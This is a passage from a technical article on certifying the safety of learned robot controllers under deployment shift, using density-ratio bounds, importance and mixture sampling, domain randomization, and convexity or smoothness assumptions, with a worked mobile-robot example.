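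This advantage disappears when the tolerance is strict. At 1%, the group fills the whole tolerance and the average is 21. For a mobile robot with a target of 10⁻⁴, the bound depends on the ratio over the worst 10⁻⁴ of deployment conditions, and that ratio is often close to c.

The largest ratio matters less in large samples. Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, proves that the coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N exactly when the chi-squared divergence is finite, even if the largest ratio is infinite. The result holds only as N grows without limit at a fixed tolerance, so it gives no guarantee for a particular N.

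### Clipping, rejection sampling and weighted tests

Clipping caps every ratio at a cutoff. This changes the target distribution slightly, and the engineer has to subtract the change from the tolerance. In the example with the ratio of 21, clipping at 1 lowers the tolerance from 5% to 4% and lets rejection sampling keep nearly all the data.

Pournaderi compared several methods on simulated data with this shift. Each method had to keep the error rate at or below 5% for at least 95% of calibration sets. The table shows how much wider the resulting prediction intervals were than uncorrected weighted intervals.

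| Method | 2,000 calibration points | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, tolerance divided by 21 | 99.1% | 88.3% | 81.8% |
| Weighted error test | 56.6% | 27.0% | 11.0% |
| Rejection sampling | 36.8% | 18.4% | 7.8% |
| Rejection sampling with clipping | 11.8% | 9.3% | 7.6% |
| Weighted percentile | 19.2% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| Weighted percentile with clipping | 13.5% | 9.5% | 4.8% |

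The first row uses the basic argument with c, which allows an error rate of only 0.24% on the calibration distribution and remains far too cautious even with 20,000 points. The best method is clipped rejection sampling when there is little data and the weighted percentile when there is a lot. On each of four real data sets with larger shifts, clipped rejection sampling gave the narrowest intervals.

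Rejection sampling also adds noise. When Pournaderi repeated it 300 times on the same 5,000 points, coverage ranged from 93.3% to 98.8%.

The weighted error test, which Almeida and colleagues proposed, adds up the weights of the errors and allows for chance. One version uses the observed variance and includes a term that remains even when there are no errors:

7c ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

This term is 0.011 for the robot at the site that fills half of each range. The basic bound of 0.0044 is less than half of that, so weighting the robot's clean runs this way would weaken the guarantee.

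### When the weights are estimates

If the density ratios come from site logs, Park and colleagues replace each one with an interval. They use the upper end for each failed run and the lower end for each of the others, which gives the worst case within the intervals. The probability that at least one interval misses the true ratio is added to β.

For a clean test, only the lower ends matter. Suppose the engineer knows each ratio at the half-range site to within 20%. Rejection sampling must then raise c by 20% and lower the ratios by 20%, so it keeps about 1,040 runs instead of 1,562, and its bound rises from 0.0044 to 0.0066. The basic argument raises only c, which gives a bound of 0.0053.

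Park and colleagues compared these approaches on images of 345 kinds of objects in six styles. They calibrated on all the styles together and tested on one at a time. For each image, the system returned a set of labels that had to include the correct one at least 90% of the time. These are the results for sketches:

| Method | Error rate | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the shift | 14.2% | 13 |
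| Dividing the tolerance by the largest ratio | 2.0% | 142 |
| Rejection sampling with estimated ratios | 9.7% | 28 |
| Rejection sampling with intervals for the ratios | 7.8% | 40 |

Estimates without intervals were unreliable elsewhere. On artificially corrupted photographs, rejection sampling with estimated ratios returned all 1,000 possible labels. Another version that estimated the ratios from histograms exceeded the permitted error rate on three of the six styles. The version with intervals stayed within the limit in every test.

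A poor estimate of the largest ratio can ruin a guarantee even if the other errors are harmless. In one of Pournaderi's experiments, the true maximum was 4.07, but a flexible density estimate in five dimensions gave 36. The resulting correction was 19.6 percentage points, nearly twice the 10% tolerance, so no useful guarantee was possible. The estimate's other errors changed the coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points, because they were mostly unrelated to the prediction errors.

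Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, prove a bound that reflects this. Its main error term is the average error in the weights multiplied by a measure of how much the risk varies between conditions. If the risk is the same in all conditions, this term is zero even when the weights are wrong. In their experiments, methods that ignored the shift missed their targets more often as the calibration set grew, because the extra data only narrowed the estimate around the wrong risk.

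This product does not tighten the robot's bound, because the simulator gives a definite result for each condition. The risk is therefore 0 in some conditions and 1 in others, the greatest variation possible, and Lou and Luo's error term equals the total variation distance between the estimated and true site distributions. At the half-range site, a distance of 0.005 would more than double the deployment bound from its original 0.0044.

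## Choosing a sampling distribution that keeps the ratio small

The bounds so far assume a uniform sampling distribution. An engineer who has not yet run the final test can choose a different one, which can lower c by a factor of thousands if the engineer has some knowledge of the site.

### Training and testing on different distributions

The violation bound depends only on the test draws, so an engineer can train a controller on ranges wide enough to make it capable, then test it on narrower ones. The test ranges should closely match the conditions at the site and include all of them.

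Designers have mostly chosen training ranges by hand. In *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019) tuned them automatically, using a second simulator in place of the real world. Tuning improved the performance of two simulated legged robots by an average of 102% and 80% over default settings.

Training ranges can also be too wide to learn from. In *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023) trained a robot arm to push a box with an unknown center of mass, randomizing 17 parameters. Controllers trained on the full ranges from the start succeeded in none of 30 real-world attempts. When the ranges were widened gradually during training, the success rate was 60%.

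### Mixing a guess with the broad distribution

Suppose the engineer expects a particular site and writes down a guess g at its density. A mixture draws a share λ of the test conditions from g and the rest from the broad density u:

p(x) = λg(x) + (1 − λ)u(x)

If the guess is right, q equals g. The second term is never negative, so p is at least λq, and

w(x) = q(x)/p(x) ≤ 1/λ

This limit holds for any number of parameters and however narrow the site is.

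For the site that fills a fifth of each of the robot's six ranges, uniform sampling gives c = 15,625, and 100,000 clean runs leave the deployment bound vacuous. If the engineer instead draws 50,000 conditions from the site's box and 50,000 from the whole cube, c falls to 2. If all 100,000 runs are clean, the deployment bound is then 2 × 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.00014.

In importance sampling, drawing a share λ of the samples from the target distribution limits every weight to 1/λ. Without those draws, the weights can become very large wherever the sampling distribution gives much less probability than the target does. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, describes this method and generally sets λ between 0.1 and 0.5. The method was first published in 1987 and 1988 and grew out of estimating how likely a power company was to run out of oil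 in winter. Such shortages are rare, so the simulation sampled from a distribution that made them common and then reweighted the results.

Hesterberg tested how this protection affects accuracy in a small experiment, using 40 draws to estimate both the mean of a standard normal distribution and the probability of its upper 1% tail. When all the draws came from a distribution centered on the tail, the mean squared error for the mean was about 16. Taking a tenth of the draws from the target instead reduced it to about 0.1, while the mean squared error for the tail probability rose only from 0.068 to 0.075 squared percentage points.

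Hesterberg also recommends drawing exact shares from each component instead of picking a component at random each time. The zero-failure formula still works. If the failure probability is a under g and b under u, the probability that all N draws miss F is

(1 − a)^(λN) × (1 − b)^((1−λ)N) ≤ (1 − λa − (1 − λ)b)^N = (1 − P(F))^N

because a weighted geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean.

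### What a wrong guess costs

The broad component limits how much a wrong guess can raise the deployment bound. Since p is at least (1 − λ)u, c is at most 1/(1 − λ) times its value under purely broad sampling. With λ = 1/2, a site that fills half of each range elsewhere in the cube has c = 128 instead of 64, and its deployment bound rises from 0.0044 to 0.0088.

In six dimensions, a nearly correct guess can give a basic bound no better than a completely wrong guess would. Suppose the guessed box is the same size as the site's box but is off by a tenth of its width in every parameter. It then covers 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the site's box. In the other 47%, draws come only from the broad component, so the ratio is 31,250 and the basic bound is vacuous. Treating those conditions as leftover mass gives a bound of 0.47.

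With few parameters, a safety margin solves this problem without loosening the bound much. If the engineer makes the guessed box 20% wider in each of the six parameters, the box contains the displaced site, and the sampling density inside it falls by a factor of 1.2⁶ ≈ 3. The ratio bound c is then about 6, and the deployment bound is 4.1 × 10⁻⁴. But the margin makes c depend on the number of parameters again. With sixty parameters, the same 20% margin would multiply c by about 56,000.

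### Several types of site

A company that expects K types of site can draw an equal share of the conditions from each, which keeps c at or below K for every type. With twenty warehouses, 5,000 runs each and β = 0.001, a test with no violations gives a deployment bound of 0.0014 that holds for all twenty simultaneously. If the company judged each warehouse only on its own 5,000 runs, it would have to divide β by twenty, and each bound would be 0.0020.

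The drawback of pooling is that a failure in any warehouse raises ε, and with it the bound for all the others. If a site combines several types, its c is below the limit K. For example, c is at most 10 if the site's conditions come equally from two of the twenty types.

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixture of test conditions to decide whether a learned controller may run an industrial process such as papermaking. Its "deployment contract" specifies the test distribution, the highest acceptable failure probability and a conventional controller to fall back on. The test distribution is 70% nominal conditions and 30% stress conditions, such as noisy sensors or delayed commands. A plant with only nominal conditions therefore has c at most 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43, and one with only stress conditions has c at most 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33. The contract allows a failure probability of up to 5%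 on the mixture, so a controller that meets this limit could fail in up to 7.1% of nominal conditions or 16.7% of stress conditions.

Jang and colleagues also use separate samples for training and calibration. They search for conditions near the edge of failure and train a model to predict from the results whether a controller is safe. They then calibrate the model on fresh draws from the contract, because the search deliberately oversamples near-failures. In simulation, 4.4% of the controllers they approved were unsafe. This rose to 7.2% when conditions departed from the contract by 10% and to 19.4% when they departed by 30%, although regular recalibration reduced the last figure to 9.2%.

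### The smallest possible ratio

When the candidate sites overlap, the equal mixture's limit of K is too cautious. Suppose a sampling density p has ratio bound c for every candidate q₁, …, q_K. Then cp(x) is at least as large as the highest candidate density at every x. Integrating both sides gives

c ≥ ∫ max(q₁(x), …, q_K(x)) dx

Sampling in proportion to the highest candidate density achieves equality. If the candidates don't overlap, the integral of that density is K, the number of candidates, and the equal mixture is already the best choice. If they are all the same, the integral is 1.

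The same argument shows when no sampling distribution can improve on uniform sampling. Suppose the site could be any box spanning a fifth of each range in the cube. The highest candidate density is then 15,625 at every point, so the integral is also 15,625. Uniform sampling already achieves this ratio, so only more information about the site can reduce c.

Heinlein and colleagues achieved a ratio of 2.05 for 25 normal distributions with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. They searched among normal sampling distributions, and the best had mean 0.15 and standard deviation 2.03. The equal-mixture rule would guarantee only a ratio c ≤ 25.

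This sampling distribution is wider than every candidate because being narrower than even one would give it thinner tails and make c infinite, while being too wide increases c only in proportion to its standard deviation. When Heinlein and colleagues minimized other distances, which allow thin tails, the best standard deviations were between 1.48 and 1.75.

The best normal distribution for covering every mean and standard deviation in those intervals has a standard deviation of 2.14 and gives c = 2.46. The integral above is 2.13, so even an ideally shaped distribution would lower c only slightly. The ratios still multiply across parameters, so if each of the robot's six parameters had its own family of 25 candidates like this one, c would be 2.05⁶ ≈ 74 and the deployment bound would be 0.0051.

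### Distributions fitted to site logs

An obvious candidate for g comes from offline domain randomization, which fits the simulator's parameters to site data. *DROPO*, one such method, chooses the mean and covariance of a normal distribution that make the recorded movements most likely. The fitted distribution can easily be too narrow.

Fickinger and colleagues proved that the fit narrows to a single set of parameters, which is the right outcome for a machine that never changes. At a site where conditions vary, a log from a week of standard loads could produce a similarly narrow fit for payload. If the engineer sampled only from that fit, c would be infinite for a later month with more varied loads.

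The fitted mean can also be wrong. If the robot never brakes hard during the recording, many friction values may fit the log equally well. Fickinger and colleagues show that the fit then approaches the set of distributions that are consistent with the data, so it may not recover the true parameters.

An engineer can allow for both errors by widening the fit before the test. Suppose the fit has the right standard deviations, and the engineer multiplies them by 1.5 in all six parameters. If the means are also right, c is 11.4. If every mean is off by half a standard deviation, c is 21. Multiplying by 1.1 instead would give c = 1.8 in the first case but 63 in the second. If half of the 100,000 runs use the fit widened by 1.5 and half use the uniform cube, the deployment bound is at most 0.0029, even when the means are off by that much.

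### Automatically widened ranges

Other methods widen the randomization during training without any real data. OpenAI introduced automatic domain randomization in 2019 for a robot hand that solves a Rubik's cube. As Tiboni and colleagues describe it, training starts with almost no randomization. The algorithm tests the controller at the boundary of each parameter's range and extends the range if the controller performs well enough there.

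Tiboni and colleagues widen all the ranges together by maximizing entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, subject to a minimum success rate. Each round has four steps:

1. Train the controller on conditions from the current distribution.
2. Use importance weighting on the same episodes to estimate its success rate under nearby distributions.
3. Move to the nearby distribution with the highest entropy that still meets the minimum success rate.
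4. If the current distribution no longer meets the minimum, first look for a nearby one with a higher success rate.

Widening is helpful for c only until the range covers the site. For a uniform site inside a uniform range,

log c = entropy of P − entropy of Q

so any further increase in entropy makes c larger. Consider a site in the center of the cube that fills a fifth of each range. While the training range is smaller than the site, c is infinite. It drops to 1 when the range matches the site, rises to 64 when the range is twice as wide in every parameter, and reaches 15,625 when the range fills the cube.

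The final training distribution may also contain far too many failures for a safety test. Tiboni and colleagues set the minimum success rate at 50%, because a lower requirement allows more varied training. If the controller fails in half of those conditions, a deployment bound from that distribution can be below 1 only if c is below 2. The success rates from training cannot replace a separate test on conditions like the site's, because the weighted estimates can be too high, as Tiboni and colleagues note.

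Boundary-based widening also tends to stop expanding the range where the controller begins to perform poorly. If a site's conditions extend beyond that boundary, c is infinite, and the uncovered conditions are probably among the most dangerous.

### Certifying on samples from deployment

Testing the controller under real deployment conditions avoids the transfer and exposes errors in the simulator's physics. A bound of 0.001 then takes only 6,905 clean runs.

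A fresh test is especially important when a change to the controller alters the conditions it meets. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, studied a simulated car overtaking on a highway, with a learned safety controller that takes over when the main controller seems about to cause a collision. They calibrated the takeover threshold on drives that had used a different threshold, so the finished system could reach situations that were rare in the calibration data. With the same calibration target, one learned model led to violations in 22% of 50 trials and another in 2%.

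Tabbara and colleagues therefore add a second phase, which tests the finished system on new, independent starting conditions from the deployment distribution. If the test has no failures, their bound is the same as the one from the zero-failure formula. Their deployment distribution is simulated, so the failures in this test were harmless.

In electricity grids, sampling from deployment is safe and practical. Operators need to know whether the loss of any single line would overload another, but a full calculation for every line takes too long. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) uses a quick approximation to decide which calculations to skip. In each control period, the method also runs the full calculation on a random sample of possible outages and uses the results to limit the violation rate among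 those it skips.

Manoharan's method draws every sample from the current state of the grid, so its guarantee holds however conditions change. In tests on three networks, it stayed within the permitted violation rate of 15% on all of them and avoided 29% to 75% of the full calculations. Thresholds calibrated on past data had violation rates of 50% to 86% on two of the networks as conditions became more stressed. The method requires a trustworthy check, a sample chosen without regard to the outcome, and a new sample in every period.

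The mobile robot meets these requirements less easily, because checking a real condition means driving in it. If its true failure probability were 0.001, a test of 6,905 runs would cause about seven collisions on average. A robot ten times as safe would still have an even chance of completing the test without a collision. A human supervisor can prevent some of the damage, but must then count every intervention that averted a collision as a failure. The test is also impossible before the site exists, and runs from one summer provide little evidence about icy winter floors.

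Jang and colleagues recommend complementing simulation with "shadow mode", in which a new controller receives live data and calculates its commands while another system stays in charge. This is much safer than putting the new controller in charge, and the engineer can replay the recorded conditions in the simulator. However, those are the conditions the other system encountered, and the new controller might drive into different ones.

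### Dividing a fixed number of runs

When the engineer has one guess at the deployment distribution and one broad distribution, splitting the runs equally between them is a sensible default. The resulting deployment bound is at most about twice the bound from putting every run into the better of the two.

If the engineer has a target for each kind of site, the targets determine the shares. Let cⱼ be the ratio bound for site type j when all draws come from its own component, including any margin. To reach a deployment bound of δⱼ, that component needs about

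nⱼ = cⱼ ln(1/β)/δⱼ

clean runs. The engineer adds up these numbers. If the total exceeds the budget, some target has to be relaxed. Otherwise, the engineer scales all the numbers up by the same factor until they use the whole budget.

Suppose the robot's expected site fills a fifth of each range, and the engineer allows a 20% margin, so c₁ ≈ 3. The engineer wants a bound of 0.001 there, which takes about 20,600 runs. The engineer also wants a bound of 0.01 for any other site that fills at least half of each range. Uniform sampling gives c₂ = 64 for such a site, so this takes about 44,200 runs. The total is 64,800, so a budget of 100,000 runs allows both numbers to increase by 54%. If 31,800 runs around the expected site and 68,200 across the cube produce no violations, the bounds are 0.00065 and 0.0065.

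A third target of 0.001 for every site that fills a fifth of each range, wherever it lies, would alone take 108 million runs. The engineer should drop that target and run a new test once such a site's location is known. The engineer also has to fix the shares before the first result comes in, because moving runs away from a component that has produced failures would invalidate the bound.

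## Using what is known about where the controller fails

Knowledge of the controller can also lower the deployment bound. The factor c covers the worst case, in which the controller fails exactly where the site's conditions are densest. An engineer who can rule out that case can get a smaller bound from the robot's existing 100,000 clean runs.

### Parameters that make no difference

Suppose the robot's failures depend only on floor friction and payload. P(F) and Q(F) then depend only on how these two parameters vary in the simulator and at the site, respectively. The bound Q(F) ≤ cP(F) therefore holds with c equal to the largest ratio of the site's joint density over the two parameters to the simulator's. For a site that fills a fifth of each range, c falls from 15,625 to 5 × 5 = 25. The deployment bound, which was vacuous, becomes 25 × 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.0017.

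The engineer doesn't need to know which two parameters matter. At this site c is 25 for each of the fifteen possible pairs, and β stays the same, as it did for the twenty warehouses.

The four irrelevant parameters can follow any distribution and can depend on the relevant ones. In the earlier example of a site where two parameters vary freely and almost determine the other four, c was 6.25 million. If only those two affect failure, c is 1.

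*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) proves a similar result for classifiers, which learn from labeled examples to sort inputs into two classes. A sparse classifier uses only a few of the available features. Given enough training examples, every sparse classifier that fits them will probably also have a low error rate under a new distribution that matches the training distribution on the relevant features, even if the other features differ completely. If the distributions only partly overlap on the relevant features, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to a factor much like c. That factor ignores events too rare in deployment to push the error rate above its target, so it can be finite even when c is infinite.

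The features that matter include the ones the classifier uses, even if the correct answer doesn't depend on them. Aaronson and colleagues imagine a network trained to tell cats from dogs on photos whose top-left pixel is always red. A network that swaps its answers whenever this pixel is yellow would fit the training photos perfectly but misclassify every photo where it is yellow. Similarly, sensor bias matters if the controller brakes later when a sensor reads high, even though the bias doesn't change how far the robot slides.

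A clean test cannot confirm that a parameter is irrelevant. Suppose the controller has an additional fault that appears only when all six parameters are inside the site's box. The box fills 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the cube, so 100,000 draws would all miss it with probability 0.0017, and the robot would then fail in every run at the site. To treat a parameter as irrelevant, the engineer needs a reason based on how the robot works, such as that nothing in the controller or the motion depends on it.

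Failure can also depend on a combination of parameters. Aaronson and colleagues extend their theorem to rules that use a few weighted sums of the features. If the robot's failures depended only on the average of its six rescaled parameters, the engineer would compare the distributions of that average in the simulator and at the site. For a site that fills a fifth of each range, c would be 5 in the center of the cube but still 15,625 in a corner, because the simulator very rarely produces such extreme averages.

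### A convex, symmetric safe set

We measure each parameter as a deviation from the center of its range and call the conditions outside F the safe set. We assume this set is convex, meaning it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, and symmetric, meaning that reversing the sign of every deviation keeps a safe condition safe.

The result also needs assumptions about the site. Its parameters must vary independently within the sampled ranges, and each must have a density that is symmetric about the center and never rises with distance from it. Among all such distributions, the uniform distribution on the whole cube gives the highest failure probability. The robot's test used that distribution, so

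Q(F) ≤ P(F) ≤ ε

with no factor at all. For a centered site that fills a fifth of each range, the deployment bound is 6.9 × 10⁻⁵. The result even covers sites where a parameter has positive probability of being exactly at its center, for which c is infinite.

With one parameter, the safe set is an interval from −a to a. Every permitted density is a mixture of uniform densities on centered intervals, and the wider the interval, the smaller the share of it that lies between −a and a. With several parameters, one can widen their distributions one at a time. A slice through a convex, symmetric set at a fixed value of one parameter is largest when that value is zero, so widening that parameter's distribution never makes the robot safer.

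Barmish and Lagoa (1997), in *The uniform distribution*, proved this for the stability of control systems with uncertain coefficients. Lagoa and Barmish (2002), in *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*, call the general statement the Uniformity Principle. They had manufacturing in mind. A factory that makes 50-microfarad capacitors produces small errors more often than large ones, and the values are about as likely to be too high as too low.

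Lagoa and Barmish give the example of a polynomial of degree 14 with twelve uncertain coefficients. A linear control system is stable if every root of its characteristic polynomial has a negative real part, and two of the nominal roots have a real part of only −0.001. Kharitonov's theorem, a classical worst-case test, guarantees stability if every coefficient deviates by less than 0.021. Lagoa and Barmish allowed deviations of up to 0.03. They drew a million sets of coefficients uniformly and checked whether the polynomial's values at the critical frequencies stayed inside a rectangle around the nominal values. This condition guarantees stability, and the coefficients that meet it form a convex, symmetric set. About 99.69% of the draws met it, so, apart from sampling error, the system is stable with probability at least 0.9969 under every distribution the principle covers.

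### Safe sets that are not symmetric or not convex

The robot's safe set is unlikely to be symmetric. A heavy load on a slippery floor is dangerous, while the mirror image, a light load on a floor with good grip, is probably harmless. If the safe set is convex, the engineer can count a condition as unsafe whenever the controller fails under it or its mirror image. The remaining conditions form a convex, symmetric set. Under uniform sampling, the enlarged failure set has probability at most 2P(F), so the deployment bound is 2ε, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁴.

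Lagoa and Barmish apply this construction to four blocks connected by springs and dampers, with eight uncertain parameters. About 99% of 20,000 uniform draws satisfied the stricter, symmetric requirement. The worst-case probability of meeting the original requirement is therefore between 0.99 and 0.995.

The Uniformity Principle also holds for a safe set that is neither convex nor symmetric, as long as moving any parameters of a safe condition toward their centers always leaves it safe. To use this in the polynomial example, Lagoa and Barmish applied Kharitonov's theorem to the box between each draw and the center, and counted a draw as a success only if the entire box was stable. This raised the guaranteed probability of stability from 0.9969 to 0.99936. The mobile robot probably doesn't meet this condition. It may be safe on a very slippery floor with a light load, but increasing the payload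 toward its central value could cause a collision.

These conditions fail for a circuit with two uncertain capacitors. Its output must never exceed 96.3 volts after a step input. With both capacitors uniform over their full ranges, the circuit met this requirement with probability 0.69. Lagoa and Barmish then looked for the worst distribution of the permitted kind and found one that kept both capacitors much closer to their nominal values but lowered the probability to 0.49. A factory that made the capacitors more precisely could therefore produce more faulty circuits.

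Their search relied on the Truncation Principle: for a safe set of any shape, the lowest success probability comes from a uniform distribution on some centered box, possibly with some parameters fixed at their centers. For two capacitors, it was enough to try a grid of box sizes, with 100,000 draws for each. Lagoa and Barmish note that this grid search becomes impractical with many parameters.

The assumptions about the site can also fail, as they do for the slippery warehouse, which is off-center in two parameters. If the robot fails only in the corner with the most slippery floors and heaviest loads, its safe set can be convex while Q(F) is 4P(F), so even the factor of 2 would be too small. To use the principle, the engineer has to run a new test on a box centered on the site. That test would cover every narrower site that has the same center and independent parameters of the permitted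 kind.

Parameters with common causes need a different version of the result. Lagoa and Barmish describe one for densities that depend only on the distance from the center and never increase with that distance. Sampling must then be uniform on a ball, and the safe set only has to contain the line segment from the center to each of its points. This version allows some dependence between parameters, but it treats every direction as equally likely, so it doesn't capture the correlations caused by an old battery or a cold morning, which favor particular directions.

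### A convex safe set with normal sampling

Convexity alone is far more powerful when the sampling distribution is normal and wider than the site's. Suppose 100 normal parameters have the same means in the simulator and at the site, but their sampling standard deviations are nine times the site's. Then c is 9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁹⁵, and no test could be long enough to use the basic bound.

*On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints* (Nemirovski, 2012) shows that if the safe set is closed and convex and P(F) is at most 1/4, then Q(F) is at most 10⁻⁶. With β = 0.001, 25 clean runs establish that P(F) ≤ 1/4. A direct test at the site would need about 6.9 million clean runs to establish the same bound on Q(F).

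To see why, measure distances from the common mean in site standard deviations, assuming that the site's parameters are independent. Let S be the safe set, and let A be S shrunk toward the mean by a factor of nine. A draw from the simulator has the same distribution as nine times a draw from the site, so P(F) ≤ 1/4 means that A has probability at least 3/4 at the site. The rest of the argument has three steps:

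1. A contains every point within 0.67 of the mean. If it missed one, convexity would place all of A on one side of a flat boundary closer than 0.67 to the mean. That side has probability below 3/4, which is a contradiction.
2. S contains every point within 8 × 0.67 ≈ 5.4 of A. Any such point is nine times a weighted average of a point in A and a point in the ball from step 1, and convexity puts that average in A.
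3. A has probability at least 3/4, and extending any such set by 5.4 in every direction leaves very little outside. The worst case is a set with a single flat boundary, which moves from 0.67 to 6.07 standard deviations from the mean. The probability beyond it is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The third step uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. In *On Some Inequalities for Gaussian Measures*, Latała credits it to Borell and to Sudakov and Tsirel'son, who proved it independently in the early 1970s. In *On Tractable Approximations of Randomly Perturbed Convex Constraints*, Nemirovski derives from it a simpler formula, which gives 10⁻⁸ here.

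The limit of 10⁻⁶ is weaker because that theorem also covers many distributions that aren't normal. The theorem requires a normal distribution that dominates the site's distribution, meaning that every convex function with at most linear growth has at least as high an average under the normal distribution as under the site's. For example, if the site's parameters are independent with mean zero and lie between −h and h, a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.25h dominates their distribution. For a target of 10⁻⁶, the simulator's standard deviation has to be about 8.6 times this value.

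Without convexity, we could learn almost nothing about the site from these runs. In 100 dimensions, a typical simulator draw is about 90 site standard deviations from the mean, while a typical deployment condition is about 10 away. A controller that failed everywhere within 20 standard deviations would pass almost any test and fail in almost every deployment run. A convex safe set cannot have such a hole, because if two conditions on opposite sides of the mean are safe, everything between them is safe too.

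Nemirovski contrasts this method with importance sampling. The simulator's draws give only an upper bound on Q(F), which is what a safety case needs. They cannot give an estimate, so after the test it is still unknown whether Q(F) is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻¹⁶.

Small violations of the equal-means assumption can add up. If each of the 100 site means is off by 0.07 sampling standard deviations, together they can move the site 0.7 sampling standard deviations toward the flat boundary, which may be only 0.67 away. The robot could then fail in 59% of deployment runs even though P(F) is 1/4. A longer clean test would allow larger shifts, because the nearest possible boundary would be farther from the mean.

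Very small bounds also depend on the tails of the site's distribution, which nobody has measured. If the mobile robot's six parameters were normal, with a sampling spread twice the site's, and its safe set were convex, its 100,000 clean runs would give a deployment bound of about 10⁻¹⁴, compared with 0.0044 from the density ratio. The smaller bound holds only if the site's parameters stay normal out to 7.6 standard deviations. Wide normal sampling can also produce conditions that don't exist, such as negative friction.

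### A smooth safety margin

Assuming smoothness gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on a deployment distribution, so it applies even to a single fixed environment, where c is infinite. The safety margin is a number that is negative when the robot fails, and the depth of a failure is how far the margin is below zero. Suppose the margin changes by at most rL when every parameter changes by at most a fraction r of its range.

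If the robot fails with depth δ in some environment, it also fails whenever every parameter is within δ/L of its value there. These conditions form a small cube around the failure. In the worst case the failure is in a corner of the sampled range, where only a cube with sides δ/L lies inside. Its probability under uniform sampling is (δ/L)⁶, and this cannot exceed ε:

δ ≤ L ε^(1/6) ≈ 0.20L

With confidence 0.999, this limit holds for every environment in the cube. The limit is half as large for failures at least 0.10 from every edge, because their neighborhoods lie entirely inside the cube.

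Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013) prove a general version in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach*. They assume that every ball of radius r in the space of conditions has sampling probability at least g(r), where g is an increasing function. Then any design that violates a constraint with probability at most ε violates it by at most L g⁻¹(ε) under any condition in the space. For the robot, g(r) is r⁶ because of the corners.

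They also give an example where a scenario design always fails somewhere. The largest safe value of the decision is 0, but the program picks the smallest of its random draws, which is above 0 with probability 1. More draws reduce the size of the violation but never eliminate it.

A margin of at least 0.203L at the end of all 100,000 runs would rule out failures completely. The same argument then applies to the set of conditions where the margin is below 0.203L. It shows that the margin falls below that level by at most 0.203L, so it never becomes negative. If the margin is clearance and L is 1 meter, the robot must stay at least about 20 centimeters from every object in every run.

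L must account for all six parameters changing together. If each one alone can change the clearance by up to 0.3 meters across its range, L can be as large as 1.8 meters, and the required clearance rises to 36 centimeters.

Halving the depth limit by sampling takes 2⁶ = 64 times as many clean runs. With sixty parameters and the same ε, the limit is 0.85L, and random disturbances during a run add more parameters. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues note that the number of samples needed for a given precision grows exponentially with the number of uncertain parameters.

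A regular grid does better than random draws for this purpose. Six evenly spaced values per parameter give 46,656 runs, and every condition is then within a twelfth of the range of a tested one. If none of these runs fails, the depth is at most 0.083L, less than half the limit from the 100,000 random draws. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that a grid also removes the confidence parameter if the system is deterministic, because the test points are not chosen at random. However, a grid does not provide the violation bound ε needed for a transfer to other distributions.

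The smoothness bound can be very loose. In one example from Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, the constraint depends on an angle drawn uniformly from a circle. With a violation probability of 0.01, the bound on the depth is 0.044, but the largest possible depth is 0.0005. The bound is loose here because L reflects the constraint function's steepest slope, while the function is nearly flat at its peak.

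### Assumptions about a learned controller

For a very simple controller, physics can establish convexity. Suppose the robot drives at a fixed speed v and brakes when it sees an obstacle. With friction μ, a gentle downhill slope s and a command delay τ, its stopping distance is approximately

vτ + v²/(2g(μ − s))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This is a convex function of the three parameters as long as friction exceeds the slope, so the conditions with a short enough stopping distance form a convex set.

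Adaptation can make a learned controller's safe set nonconvex. For example, a controller that slows down only when it detects a slippery floor may be safe on ice and on dry concrete but collide on a damp floor, where it doesn't slow down. A logged failure between two safe conditions disproves convexity, but a log without failures can't confirm it, because any set of safe points is consistent with a convex safe set.

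Monotonicity is sometimes easier to justify than convexity. Suppose every parameter has a bad end, such as low friction or a heavy load, and moving toward it never makes the robot safer. If the robot fails in one condition, it then also fails in every condition that is at least as bad in every parameter. A failure at least 21% of the range away from every bad end would therefore make P(F) at least 0.21⁶ ≈ 8.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is more than ε. So, with confidence 0.999, the robot is safe in all conditions at least that far from the bad ends, including those at the centered site that fills a fifth of each range. Samari and colleagues describe how smoothness assumptions can be replaced by a related property, in which the system's motion preserves the order of its starting states. But the controller that collides only on damp floors violates monotonicity too, and so would a robot that tips over when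 its wheels grip too well.

Smoothness is difficult to establish because small effects can compound during a run. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) bounds how much a change in the controller can alter the robot's path, and shows that this bound grows exponentially with the number of time steps and can be far too cautious even for moderately long runs. The same compounding applies to changes in friction or payload. If a deviation can grow by 1% per step, it can grow by a factor of 145 over 500 steps, or ten seconds at 50 steps per second. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) derives a similar constant and restricts the analysis to a bounded region that contains all the trajectories, because the constants might otherwise be infinite.

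Long-run safety values for learned controllers have the same difficulty. *Bridging Adaptivity and Safety* (2025) studies fast, collision-free locomotion under varied physics, using a safety value that discounts later events by a factor γ per step. The proof that this value changes smoothly with the environment requires γ(1 + L_f) < 1, where L_f bounds the sensitivity of a single step. If γ is 0.99, L_f must be below about 0.01, which is a severe restriction.

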